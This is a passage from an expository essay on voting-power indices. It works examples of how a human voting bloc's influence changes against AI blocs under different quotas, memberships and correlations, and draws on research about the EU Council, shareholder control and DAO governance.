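With two AI blocs, raising the quota from a simple majority to two-thirds doubles people's influence if they have 40 percent of the votes and eliminates it if they have 30 percent. The effect of a stricter rule also depends on the number of rivals. If people have 20 percent of the votes and face two AI blocs, raising the quota to two-thirds reduces their influence from 1/3 to zero. If they face three, it raises their influence from zero to 1/4, because any two AI blocs then need a third partner to win. An early collapse in influence therefore depends on the combination of quota and rivals, and can't be predicted from people's share alone.

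*The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*, by Zick, Skopalik and Elkind, proves that a member's Shapley–Shubik index is highest when the quota is one vote more than all the other members hold together. This is the lowest quota that gives the member a veto. For people voting as a bloc with 30 of 100 votes, that quota is 71, and with 40 votes it is 61.

The same researchers generated random games with 30 members and looked for the quota that minimised each member's power. When the weights were close together, the worst quota for most of the smaller members was usually one more than the member's own weight. The index is symmetric, so a quota equal to everyone else's combined weight is just as bad. A member's best quota is therefore one vote away from a quota that is often its worst. If people hold 30 votes and two AI blocs hold 35 each, people have an influence of 1/3 at a quota of 71 and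 none at 70.

Another of their examples gives the members 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 votes. The member with 32 votes has 12.5 percent of the total. At a quota of 160, it is pivotal whenever the member with 128 votes is in favour and the one with 64 is against, which gives it a Banzhaf index of 1/4. At a quota of 192, it is a dummy, because it would be pivotal only if the others' yes votes totalled between 160 and 191, and no combination of their weights falls in that range.

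### When influence equals the share on average

The differences between a member's Shapley–Shubik index and its share of the votes cancel out exactly when averaged over all possible quotas. If the quota is chosen at random, with every value between zero and the total weight equally likely, a member's expected index equals its vote share. This holds for any number of members and any set of weights.

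The proof is short. Let W be the total weight and w the weight of the member in question. Take any single ordering and let T be the combined weight of the members who come before this one. The member is pivotal exactly when

T < q ≤ T + w

because the total is short of the quota before the member joins and meets it afterwards. This is a range of quotas of length w, and all of it lies between 0 and W. A random quota therefore falls inside it with probability w/W, which is the member's share. The probability does not depend on T, so it is the same in every ordering, and the average over all orderings is also w/W.

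Quotas below one half are rare in practice, but leaving them out does not change the result. Zick and colleagues note that the index is symmetric around the halfway point, so its average over all quotas from a bare majority to unanimity also equals the member's share. The next table shows this check for people with 40 votes, and then with 10, against two equal AI blocs.

| Votes | Quotas | People's influence | Average over the 50 quotas |
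|---|---|---|---|
| People 40, AI blocs 30 each | 51 to 60 | 1/3 | |
| | 61 to 70 | 2/3 | |
| | 71 to 100 | 1/3 | 40% |
| People 10, AI blocs 45 each | 51 to 55 | 1/3 | |
| | 56 to 90 | 0 | |
| | 91 to 100 | 1/3 | 10% |

In the second case, people have an influence of 1/3 under 15 of the 50 quotas and none under the other 35, so their influence averages 10 percent but is not 10 percent under any single quota. The theorem justifies using a bloc's share to estimate its influence only when the quota is completely unknown, or when the goal is an average over many decisions with widely varying quotas. But most bodies have only one or two quotas, which anyone can look up.

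The proof also works for the unnormalised Banzhaf index, with "combination of the other members' votes" in place of "ordering". It fails for the normalised Banzhaf index, which divides by a total that changes with the quota. In the 40, 30, 30 example, the normalised index averages 38.7 percent. Dubey and Shapley had already examined how the Banzhaf index depends on the quota in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979).

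The random-quota theorem would be more useful if a bloc's index at a typical fixed quota were close to its average over random quotas. Zick's *On Random Quotas and Proportional Representation in Weighted Voting Games* takes the theorem as known and calculates how far the index differs from that average. For certain distributions of weights, the index is close to the bloc's share at many quotas.

In one example from Zick and colleagues, 20 members have between 1 and 40 votes each, and a member with 5.2 percent of the total has an index close to 5.2 percent for any quota between roughly a quarter and three quarters of the votes. In another of their examples, all the weights lie between 23 and 36, and the index of the second-largest member swings widely as the quota changes. The more equal body is less predictable because when members are nearly equal, the possible totals bunch around multiples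 of the typical weight, and a small change in the quota can cross a whole bunch at once.

Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014), in *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, studied this effect by having voters choose among parties at random. In a simulation with 10,000 voters and 30 parties, each party got about 333 votes. At most quotas, all the parties had nearly the same power. But at quotas near low multiples of 333, the weakest party's expected power was only about half the average, although it had almost as many votes as the others. By symmetry, the same happens just below unanimity. At a quota of 9,668, for example, a party with 333 votes has a veto and a party with 332 does not. The differences largely disappear when the quota is near half the votes, so a simple majority is the safer rule if influence is meant to follow votes among parties of nearly equal size.

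### Penrose's limit theorem

A large membership can also make power roughly proportional to weight, without averaging over quotas. Penrose assumed this in 1952, and the claim is now called Penrose's limit theorem. Lindner (2008) states in *A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed* that, under certain conditions, the ratio between any two members' voting powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of members grows without limit and the quota stays at half the total weight. A member with three times another's votes then has about three times the power.

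It is not enough for every member's share to shrink toward zero as well, though Penrose's argument implies that this is the only other condition. Lindner and Moshé Machover showed this with a counterexample in 2004. A simple counterexample uses the odd and even numbers above. One member has a single vote, everyone else has two, and decisions need a simple majority. If the number of two-vote members is odd, the single vote can never matter. If it is even, any majority of the members wins, so the member with one vote has as much power as each of the others. As the body grows, the ratio of the one-vote member's power to a two-vote member's alternates between 0 and 1 and never approaches 1/2, the ratio of their weights. Lindner and Owen (2007) discuss other failures in *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold*.

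Lindner and Machover proved the theorem for the Banzhaf index at a quota of one half, under stricter conditions than Penrose's. They also proved it for the Shapley–Shubik index, for a large class of games and any quota that is a fixed fraction of the total weight. Lindner thinks even these conditions are probably stricter than necessary, because counterexamples tend to be contrived. In real and randomly generated bodies with many members, power is usually close to weight as long as the largest weight is not a very large multiple of the smallest.

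The US Electoral College is an example. Lindner treats each state and the District of Columbia as a bloc, using the votes allotted after the 2000 census and a quota of 270 of the 538 votes.

| Votes of one state or district | Share | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 (California) | 10.22% | 11.04% | 11.40% |
| 34 | 6.32% | 6.50% | 6.39% |
| 21 | 3.90% | 3.91% | 3.87% |
| 10 | 1.86% | 1.82% | 1.82% |
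| 3 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 0.55% |

With 51 members, a member's power differs from its share of the votes by at most about a tenth of that share. California has slightly more power than its share of the votes, and the smallest members have slightly less.

Results for random weights also support the view that power is roughly proportional to size. Jelnov and Tauman, in *Voting Power and Proportional Representation*, assumed that every division of the seats among the parties is equally likely. They found that the expected ratio of a party's power to its size approaches 1 as the number of parties grows. Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan (2016), in *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights*, studied n members whose weights are random numbers between zero and some maximum. Over a wide range of quotas, the largest member has an expected index of about 2/n, which is proportional because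 its weight is about twice the average. These results are expectations over many possible bodies, and Filmus and colleagues warn that in a particular body the index can jump after a minute change in the quota.

The theorem does not apply to a human bloc of the kind in the tables, because it requires every member's share to become negligible. A bloc that keeps 30 percent of the votes does not meet that condition, however many rivals it has. Against 99 equal AI blocs, it would have an index of 0.42 under simple majority, well above its share. The linear reading is safer if people and AI systems both vote as many small, independent members. The human members' separate Shapley–Shubik indices would then add up to roughly the human share, though that sum does not measure their power as a bloc.

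### The paradox of new members

The examples so far change blocs' shares while the membership stays fixed. In practice, a bloc's share often falls because new members join. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso found in 1976 that adding members can increase an existing member's influence even though its share falls, and called this the paradox of new members.

In the first Council of Ministers, which used the voting rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], Luxembourg's single vote could never change the outcome, because the other members' votes were all even numbers and so could never total 11. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* points out that Luxembourg would gain power if another state with one vote joined. If the quota stayed at 12, Luxembourg's share would fall from 5.9 to 5.6 percent, but its vote would be decisive when two large countries, one medium-sized country and the newcomer were in favour, giving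 11 votes. This occurs in six of the 64 possible combinations of the other members' votes, so Luxembourg's Banzhaf index would rise from zero to 3/32. Its Shapley–Shubik index would rise from zero to 2/35, or 5.7 percent, almost exactly its share.

A new member can increase an existing member's influence without being its ally or resembling it. Suppose people have 19 votes, three AI blocs have 27 each, and decisions need a simple majority. People are a dummy, because any two AI blocs have 54 of the 100 votes, while one AI bloc and people together have only 46. If a fourth AI bloc with 27 votes joins, people's share falls from 19 to 15 percent, but their Shapley–Shubik index rises from 0 to 1/5. Two AI blocs no longer have a majority of the 127 votes, and adding people's votes gives them one. If a fifth AI bloc of the same size joins, people become a dummy again, because any three AI blocs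 have a majority without people and no two have one with them. Admitting more AI members could therefore restore human influence or remove it, depending on which coalitions have a majority in the enlarged body.

The effect also appears in forecasts for the Council of the European Union, where a proposal needs the support of enough states and enough of the population. Kovács and colleagues calculated how enlargement would change power there, first by adding six Western Balkan countries to the present 27 members. The Union's population would grow by only 3.9 percent, but the number of states needed to pass a proposal would rise from 15 to 19. The count of states, in which Malta's vote is worth as much as Germany's, would therefore matter more. The members with the smallest populations would gain power on both the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices, while the largest would lose most. Slovenia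 and Latvia, near the dividing line between gainers and losers, would see no change on the Shapley–Shubik index and a slight gain on the Banzhaf index. Both indices, as used in the study, measure a state's power relative to that of the other members, so the small states might not be able to change more decisions than before.

Adding Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia as well would bring the Union to 36 members and remove the benefit. Ukraine would have 8 percent of the population and the fifth-largest share of power, and each of the present 27 members would have less power than now.

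Some large alliances would nevertheless have more voting power in the Union of 36 than in the Union of 33. If France, Germany and Poland always voted together, the three further entrants would cut the bloc's share of the population from about 41 to 37 percent. Yet its Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 46.7 to 47.4 percent, and its normalised Banzhaf index from 15.9 to 16.7 percent. Adding three states would raise the number needed for a majority by only one, from 19 to 20.

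## One organised bloc among many scattered voters

A bloc gains influence when the rest of the votes belong to many voters who each decide alone. Suppose AI systems hold 40 percent of the votes and always vote together, while people hold 60 percent and never coordinate. The AI bloc then has two thirds of the influence on the Shapley–Shubik index and practically all of it on the Banzhaf index, even though people could win every vote by uniting. These and the other human–AI figures below are worked examples that assume a simple majority and, until the last example, that everyone votes.

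### Oceanic games

Game theorists model this case as an oceanic game, in which a few large members face a mass of voters whose individual weights are vanishingly small. Milnor and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games II*, chose the word "ocean" to suggest "the total lack of order or cohesion" among the small voters. Real electorates are finite, but Shapiro and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games, I*, justified the idealisation by proving that when a block of votes is split among many players, the other players' indices approach a limit as the largest fragment shrinks to zero.

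With one large bloc, the limit is easy to find. Let the bloc's share be w, below one half, so that the ocean has 1 − w. In a random ordering, the bloc is equally likely to arrive at any point in the stream of small voters. If a fraction u of the ocean comes before it, the total so far is u(1 − w), and the bloc is pivotal when

u(1 − w) < 1/2 ≤ u(1 − w) + w

This holds when u lies between (1/2 − w)/(1 − w) and (1/2)/(1 − w). Every value of u from zero to one is equally likely, so the bloc's Shapley–Shubik index is the length of this range:

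w/(1 − w)

A bloc with 40 percent of the votes has an index of 2/3, and one with a third of the votes has an index of 1/2. The formula works even without a large number of scattered voters. If the AI bloc has 40 votes and 60 people have one each, the bloc's index is 40/61, or about 66 percent.

The remaining third is the sum of people's separate indices. If they voted as a bloc, their 60 percent would make them a dictator with an index of 1.

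The Banzhaf index treats each small voter as equally likely to vote yes or no, so in a very large ocean almost exactly half vote yes. People therefore contribute about 30 of their 60 votes to every proposal. The AI bloc raises the total to 70 by voting yes and leaves it at 30 by voting no, so it decides every proposal. Dubey and Shapley proved a general version of this result. Leech uses it to calculate the index by removing the ocean, subtracting half its votes from the quota, and treating what remains as an ordinary game among the large members. Here the quota falls from 50 to 20, and the AI bloc's 40 votes exceed that. For a single bloc with a share of w, the reduced quota is always w/2, so in the limit even a bloc with 1 percent of the votes has all the power.

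A high enough quota removes the AI bloc's power. If a proposal needs 75 percent of the votes, 30 percent from people voting in favour and 40 percent from the bloc are not enough. Practically nothing passes, so the bloc's Banzhaf index falls from 1 to 0.

Straffin's two models of opinion explain why the indices disagree. The Banzhaf index assumes that people vote independently, so a very large population always splits evenly and an AI bloc with 40 percent of the votes decides the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that every level of support is equally likely. The same bloc then decides only when between one sixth and five sixths of people are in favour, which is two thirds of the time. Otherwise, more than five sixths of people agree and win whatever the bloc does. Contested proposals probably divide people more evenly than this second model assumes, in which case two thirds underestimates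 the bloc's influence.

### The square-root effect

How large does a bloc have to be in a finite electorate? Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, provides the formula. Suppose m of n voters form a bloc and the other n − m each toss a fair coin. The margin among the others, their yes votes minus their no votes, averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(n − m). The bloc can change the result whenever this margin is smaller than m in either direction. For large n, the probability is about

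2Φ(m/√(n − m)) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In an electorate of a million, the margin among the others is typically around 1,000 votes. A bloc of 2,000 therefore decides about 95 percent of votes, although it has only 0.2 percent of the electorate.

The typical margin grows with the square root of the electorate's size, so the share of votes a bloc needs shrinks as the electorate grows. For the same 95 percent, a bloc needs about 200 votes out of 10,000 (2 percent), but only about 20,000 out of 100 million (0.02 percent).

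A lone voter's influence also depends on the square root of the number of voters, n. The voter is pivotal only if everyone else ties, and the probability of that is about 0.80/√n, or one in 1,250 in an electorate of a million. Penrose's proposal to give nations in a world assembly votes in proportion to the square root of their populations rests on the same result. If one country has four times the population of another, each of its citizens has half the chance of swinging their country's position, so the larger country needs twice the voting power for citizens of both to have equal influence.

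The 95 percent figure does not apply to a real mass electorate. If a million people tossed coins, nearly every result would fall between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, but real results vary much more. Gelman uses the coin-tossing model for legislatures but considers it inappropriate for large electorates, where voters' preferences are correlated.

The next table adds an intermediate case, in which support among the scattered voters varies around an even split with a standard deviation of five percentage points. About two-thirds of proposals then get between 45 and 55 percent of these voters' support. The five-point figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

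| Bloc's share | Every level of support equally likely (Shapley–Shubik) | Support usually between 45 and 55 percent | Fair coins, a million voters (Banzhaf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| 10% | 11% | 73% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% | 99% | 100% |
| 40% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

For small blocs, the Banzhaf result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the other voters decide by independent coin flips. If opinion shifts by a few points from one proposal to the next, a bloc with 0.2 percent of the votes loses nearly all its influence. The result for a bloc of 40 percent is much more robust, because the people who hold the other 60 percent must split by more than five to one to outvote it. If nine in ten of them oppose a proposal that the bloc supports, their 54 votes in every 100 defeat it. A scattered human majority would therefore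 be safest on questions where people nearly all agree, and would have little say on questions that divide them.

### Why voters form blocs, and who loses

Scattered voters who face a bloc have a reason to form one of their own. Gelman studies this choice from an individual member's point of view. A bloc votes internally and then casts all its votes for the side that won. A member's vote therefore matters only if it swings the bloc and the bloc then swings the result. In Gelman's example, nine voters decide by simple majority, and each chooses a side by flipping a fair coin.

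| Arrangement | Power of a bloc member | Power of an outsider | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate voters | | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | | 0.250 |

With a single bloc of three and six outsiders, a member swings the bloc if the other two members disagree, which has a probability of 1/2. The bloc's three votes then swing the result if the outsiders split 3–3 or 4–2, which has a probability of 50/64. A bloc member is therefore pivotal with a probability of 1/2 × 50/64, or 0.391. An outsider is pivotal only if the other five outsiders split 4–1 against the bloc, which has a probability of 5/32, or 0.156.

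Average voting power is lower in every arrangement with blocs than when all nine voters vote separately. If each voter decides by a fair coin toss, a voter's power depends only on the chance of being on the winning side. A simple majority vote always puts as many voters as possible on that side, while blocs can put fewer there. For example, a bloc of five that splits 3–2 internally can pass a proposal that only three of the nine voters support.

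Gelman describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all of them make it. Starting from nine separate voters, three can each raise their power from 0.273 to 0.391 by forming a bloc. The other six each drop to 0.156 and can recover to 0.250 by forming two more blocs, but all nine then have less power than they started with. The dilemma is unusual because cooperating within a bloc is the selfish choice. The three-bloc arrangement is also unstable, because all three blocs would gain by merging back into one body of nine, after which some members would again gain by forming a bloc. Gelman conjectures, but has not proved, that this instability is general.

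In a large electorate of n voters, a member of the only bloc, which has m members, has a power of about √(2/πm) × (2Φ(m/√(n − m)) − 1). The first factor is the member's chance of swinging the bloc, and the second is the bloc's chance of swinging the result. As the bloc grows, the first falls and the second rises, and their product is highest when the bloc has about 1.4√n members. In an electorate of a million, a bloc of that size has 1,400 members, each with a power of 1.8 percent, about 22 times that of a voter when there are no blocs. If all voters join blocs, each has a power of about 0.64/√n, a fifth less than if there were no blocs.

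The best bloc size of 1.4√n applies to members who want a say within their bloc. AI systems that always agree don't need to win an internal vote, so their bloc's influence over the result keeps rising as the bloc grows well beyond that size.

Gelman also lets voters have different probabilities of voting yes. Three equal voters all gain power from forming a bloc if each one's probability is between 21 and 79 percent. A large group of voters who already agree gains none, because no member is likely to swing the internal vote. That conclusion seems of little use to people defending a shared interest, since they presumably care more about winning than about casting the deciding vote. Gelman notes that the results can change if one measures satisfaction with the outcome instead of power.

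### A united human minority

The arithmetic is the same if the two sides change places. If people hold 40 percent of the votes and vote as a bloc, while many AI systems hold the other 60 percent and vote independently, people have two thirds of the influence by the Shapley–Shubik index and practically all of it by the Banzhaf index. If each AI system voted as if by coin toss, 2,000 people voting as a bloc in an electorate of a million would decide the outcome 95 percent of the time.

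The intermediate column of the table shows how human influence might decline in such a world. If support among AI systems usually lies between 45 and 55 percent, a human bloc with 40 percent of the votes decides practically every outcome, and one with 20 percent decides 99 percent of them. That figure drops to 73 percent at a share of 10 percent, 40 percent at a share of 5 percent and 8 percent at a share of 1 percent. People could lose half of a 40 percent share with almost no effect on their influence, and most of the decline would come after their share fell below 20 percent.

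This depends on people voting together even when many of them disagree with the bloc's position, and on the AI votes dividing fairly evenly. If 60 percent of AI votes regularly go the same way, a human bloc with 10 percent of all votes can never overturn the result, because the AI majority already has 54 of every 100 votes. People would need more than a sixth of all votes to overturn it. A modest shared leaning among AI systems could therefore remove a small human bloc's influence even if the systems never agreed to vote together.

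### Minority control of companies

We can use companies to test which index better describes a large holder among scattered ones, because financiers have long had views about how many shares it takes to control a company. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied large American corporations in the 1920s, put the figure at about 20 percent. They called this working control, meaning that the holder can attract enough votes from scattered owners to win, and nobody else has a large enough stake to organise a majority. The London Stock Exchange's listing rules set the threshold for a controlling shareholding at 30 percent.

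Leech turned these judgments into criteria for a power index. The largest shareholder's index should almost always be close to 1 for a holding above 30 percent, often for one between 20 and 30 percent, sometimes for one between 15 and 20 percent, and almost never for a smaller one. The index should also tend to fall as the second-largest holding grows.

The test covered 444 large British companies, none with a majority owner, using holdings from 1985 or 1986. Leech had data only on holdings above 0.25 percent, so he calculated each index twice, once with the remaining shares in as few hands as the data allowed and once with them treated as an ocean. Four of the companies show the difference between the indices most clearly. The last two columns give the largest shareholder's power, with a range where the two calculations differ noticeably.

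| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 28% | 98–100% |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 25% | 20–23% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 45% | 93–97% |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 36% | 37–55% |

The largest shareholder in Sun Life had nearly the same size holding as the largest in Liberty. Sun Life's other shareholders all had small holdings, whereas Liberty's two largest shareholders could cancel each other out and leave the decision to the remaining 55 percent. The Banzhaf index differs enormously between the two companies, but the Shapley–Shubik index hardly differs. Securicor and Bulgin show the same contrast at a higher level of ownership.

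The Shapley–Shubik index was also too low for shareholders whom experts would regard as in control. In 19 companies the largest holding was above 40 percent. The largest shareholder's Banzhaf index exceeded 0.95 in 18 of these, but its Shapley–Shubik index exceeded 0.9 in only three or four. The exception for the Banzhaf index was the M&G Group, where the largest shareholder had 43 percent and another had 32 percent. Leech concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index should be rejected as a measure of shareholders' power, and found no reason in the results to reject the Banzhaf index.

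The Banzhaf index met the criteria less well than this verdict suggests. In the 30 companies with a largest holding of 30 to 40 percent, where the criterion was "almost always", it exceeded 0.95 in 11 by one calculation and 14 by the other. In the 85 companies with a largest holding of 20 to 30 percent, it did so in four and ten respectively. Leech allows for exceptions where several large holders compete, which may explain many of these cases, but the evidence against the Shapley–Shubik index is stronger than the evidence for the Banzhaf index.

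The criteria are also rules of thumb about control, not records of who changed a decision. Leech argues that voting records would be little help, because powerful shareholders usually exert their influence in private before any meeting. The test assumes that large shareholders cannot take more than their share of the profits, so it concerns influence over a company's decisions and is not evidence against using the Shapley–Shubik index for bargaining over a prize. Researchers still use pivotal-player measures for corporate control. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) lists them as one of six families of methods.

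### Voting with tokens

Blockchain projects, most of whose records are public, provide more recent evidence about large holders among scattered ones. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members run an online project by voting with tokens that they can usually buy and sell. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

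Many smaller holders had the right to vote but could not or did not use it. In 36 of the DAOs, tokens carry votes only after their owners register them, and on average owners had registered 21 percent of the eligible tokens. Many of the other tokens were on exchanges or in lending programs, which often provide no way to vote.

Some token owners gave up their votes for convenience. Curve, a DAO that runs a trading service, pays a share of its profits to holders who lock up their tokens for up to four years. An intermediary called Convex locks tokens for their owners and gives the owners substitutes they can sell at any time. The owners keep most of the income but lose the votes. Convex had 53 percent of the voting power in Curve, and similar intermediaries had 57 percent in Angle and 65 percent in Balancer. If an intermediary casts these votes together, it can win any simple majority vote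 on its own. The share of income that small holders receive from such a project is therefore a poor measure of their influence over it.

Scattered votes can also become a bloc through delegation. A holder keeps the tokens but lends the votes to a delegate, who casts them together with those of other holders. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, analysed the records of five DAOs up to June 2025. In the Ethereum Name Service, which manages readable names for blockchain accounts, a single delegate had half of all delegated voting power. It took 13 delegates to pass half in Compound and 16 in Uniswap. About 92 percent of Uniswap's delegations are from accounts to themselves, so counting how many accounts each delegate represents makes Uniswap look much more equal than it is.

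Delegation concentrates voting power further in some DAOs, but not in all. Pahari and colleagues compared the ten largest delegates with the ten largest direct voters. In a fifth of the DAOs, the delegates' combined share of voting power was more than five percentage points higher, and in Gitcoin it was 19.5 points higher. In about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation, the difference was negligible.

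Zhang and colleagues proved that no weighted voting rule keeps Banzhaf power proportional to holdings in every case. They also examined how far a real system, Project Catalyst, departs from proportionality. Project Catalyst distributes money from the treasury of the Cardano blockchain. In a recent round, about 7,050 accounts voted on more than 1,600 proposals. The programme ranks proposals by the total holdings of their supporters and funds them in order until the budget runs out. The last project funded needed the support of about 7 percent of the stake, which was therefore the effective quota.

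The median account held 3,604 tokens and the largest held 182 million. Zhang and colleagues' own research project won funding in this round, and a single large holder cast 92 percent of the votes for it. That holder's support did not guarantee success, since three other projects it supported went unfunded when the money ran out. Another project won with more than 500 million votes and no support from the largest holder.

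Zhang and colleagues then simulated voting bodies of 30 to 80 members with similarly unequal holdings. Normalised Banzhaf power was closest to proportional to holdings when the quota was near one half, and became less proportional as the quota moved towards either extreme. It was also less proportional than in simulations with more equal holdings. They conclude that voting power in Catalyst is out of proportion to stake because holdings are unequal and the quota is low.

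Coin tossing is a poor model of voting in Catalyst, however, because there are so many proposals that most voters can support only a few. If thousands of small holders tossed a fair coin on each proposal, nearly every proposal would get about half their stake, far above the 7 percent it needs, and a large holder's support would hardly ever matter. In practice, a proposal may get only a few percent from small holders. A holder with 5 percent of the stake then decides whether it reaches 7 percent whenever everyone else's support is between 2 and 7 percent.

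Low turnout can increase a bloc's influence further. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Voting-Bloc Entropy* that a measure of decentralisation should count voters with closely aligned interests as one bloc, however many accounts they use. In one of their examples, half of all tokens go unused, and large holders with 12.6 percent of all tokens can defeat a proposal that the other voters favour by two to one. About 24.9 percent of all tokens are cast in favour and 25.1 percent against.

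Turnout matters in the same way to the AI bloc with 40 percent. If a proposal needs only a majority of the votes cast and the AI systems always vote, the bloc has a majority on its own whenever people cast fewer than two thirds of their votes. If people cast half of them, for example, the bloc has 40 of the 70 votes cast.

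## Whether AI systems would act as one bloc or many

Every power index needs a list of members, and there is no obvious list for AI systems. Suppose people hold 40 of 100 votes and vote as a bloc, AI systems hold the other 60, and a proposal needs 51. People can have two thirds of the influence or none, depending on which AI systems count as one member. As before, these figures are worked examples, not estimates.

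### Who counts as a member

Suppose the 60 AI votes belong to 15 running copies of each of four models, with one vote per copy. Two developers made two models each, and six owners direct ten copies each. The table gives people's influence if each group votes as a bloc and separate groups vote independently.

| What counts as one AI member | AI members | Shapley–Shubik index of people | Banzhaf index of people |
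|---|---|---|---|
| Each running copy | 60 with 1 vote | 40/61 | almost 1 |
| Each model | 4 with 15 votes | 3/5 | 7/8 |
| Each owner | 6 with 10 votes | 4/7 | 7/8 |
| Each developer | 2 with 30 votes | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All AI systems together | 1 with 60 votes | 0 | 0 |

Copies of one AI model are candidates for a bloc because they have the same learned parameters and tend to answer the same question in the same way, though in use they rarely face the same question. One copy may work for a bank and another for the bank's regulator, with different instructions and information. Treating all of a developer's models as one bloc is better if the developer can retrain or instruct them all at once, because a single decision can then change all their votes.

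If AI systems reliably do what their owners tell them, the owners are the real members. The 60 votes are then human votes too, so humans as a whole control more than 40 percent of the vote, but this doesn't help people who own no AI systems. If one owner directs all 60 copies, that owner is a dictator and all other voters are dummies.

### Measuring partial unity

Most groups act partly as a bloc and partly as separate members. An index with prior unions, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, can represent this. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025) explain in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* that members who tend to cooperate form a union before the bargaining starts. Each union bargains with the others as a single member, then divides its share among its own members. A member gets more if it could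 have formed a majority with other unions without its partners. Owen's index adapts the Shapley–Shubik index in this way, and the Banzhaf–Owen value does the same for the Banzhaf index.

In the voting game [51; 40, 30, 20, 10], people have 40 votes, one developer's only model has 30, a second developer's two models have 20 and 10, and winning takes 51. The game has the same winning coalitions as [6; 4, 3, 2, 1]. If the second developer's two models form a union, Owen's index uses only the orderings in which they arrive one right after the other.

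| Member | Votes | Index without unions | Index with the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| First developer's model | 30 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Second developer's larger model | 20 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second developer's smaller model | 10 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The larger model gets most of the union's index of 1/3 because it and people together have a majority, while the smaller model and people would be one vote short. The two models have a combined index of 1/3 with or without the union. But when they unite, people lose a fifth of their influence, all of which goes to the first developer, even though it isn't part of the union.

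With prior unions, two members either belong to the same union or do not. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) instead gives every coalition a graded cohesion score, which might reflect how close its members' views are. A coalition's probability is proportional to its usual weight in the index multiplied by its cohesion score raised to a power b. At b = 0 cohesion has no effect, and a larger b makes it matter more.

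In one example, three players have 45, 35 and 20 percent of the votes and any two make a majority, so each starts with a third of the power. The largest player fits badly with the other two (those pairs score 0.20 and 0.05), who fit well with each other (0.90). As b rises, the largest player's index falls towards zero. People with 45 percent of the votes could be in that position if two AI systems worked together much more easily than either worked with people.

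The AfD, a far-right German party, won 152 of the 629 seats that Pitz and Ferraz count in the 2025 Bundestag, for example. This gives it a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.233, the same as the Social Democrats with 120 seats. If the other parties refuse every coalition with it, its cohesion-weighted index is zero. The method does not change the power of a member with an absolute majority, so disunity of this kind would not weaken a single AI bloc with 60 votes. The method's main drawback is that the analyst has to choose both the scores and b, and for AI systems both would be guesses.

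A third approach models how strongly members' votes are correlated. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the Banzhaf index to teams whose members follow a leader only with some probability. Zwillinger asks, for example, how much more united Republicans in the US Senate would have had to be to match the Democrats' power to end a debate.

A small example shows how correlation can turn several voters into one. Suppose people have 40 votes and three AI systems have 20 each. People need only one AI system for a majority, and the AI systems need all three, so people are pivotal unless the three AI systems agree. Let each AI system be equally likely to vote yes or no, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of their votes. Any two then agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Among three voters, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does, and it follows that all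 three agree with probability (1 + 3ρ)/4. People's chance of being pivotal is therefore

3(1 − ρ)/4

This is 3/4, the ordinary Banzhaf index, if the votes are independent. It falls to 3/8 at a correlation of 0.5 and to zero at a correlation of 1, when the three AI systems are in effect one bloc with 60 votes.

In large groups, the source of the correlation matters too. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) compares the margins between yes and no votes that different sources produce. A million independent voters have an expected margin of about 800 votes. If voters share a bias that varies from one proposal to the next, the expected margin grows in proportion to the number of voters instead of its square root. For a million voters, it is 500,000 votes when every level of bias is equally likely. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted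 Voting Systems* (2017) treats both of Straffin's models as special cases of such a shared bias. A single bloc is another special case, in which the bias is always total, toward either yes or no.

Voters may also influence each other directly. Kirsch and Langner use a model from the physics of magnetism in which each voter prefers to agree with the rest, and β is the strength of that preference. The expected margin between the two sides grows with the square root of the number of voters when β is below 1, and in proportion to the number when β is above 1. For a million voters, it is about 2,500 votes at β = 0.9 and about 500,000 at β = 1.1. A slight increase in how much AI systems copy each other could therefore make them vote almost as a bloc.

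### How alike AI systems decide

Most evidence on how similarly AI systems decide concerns their mistakes, because accurate models agree on right answers anyway. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

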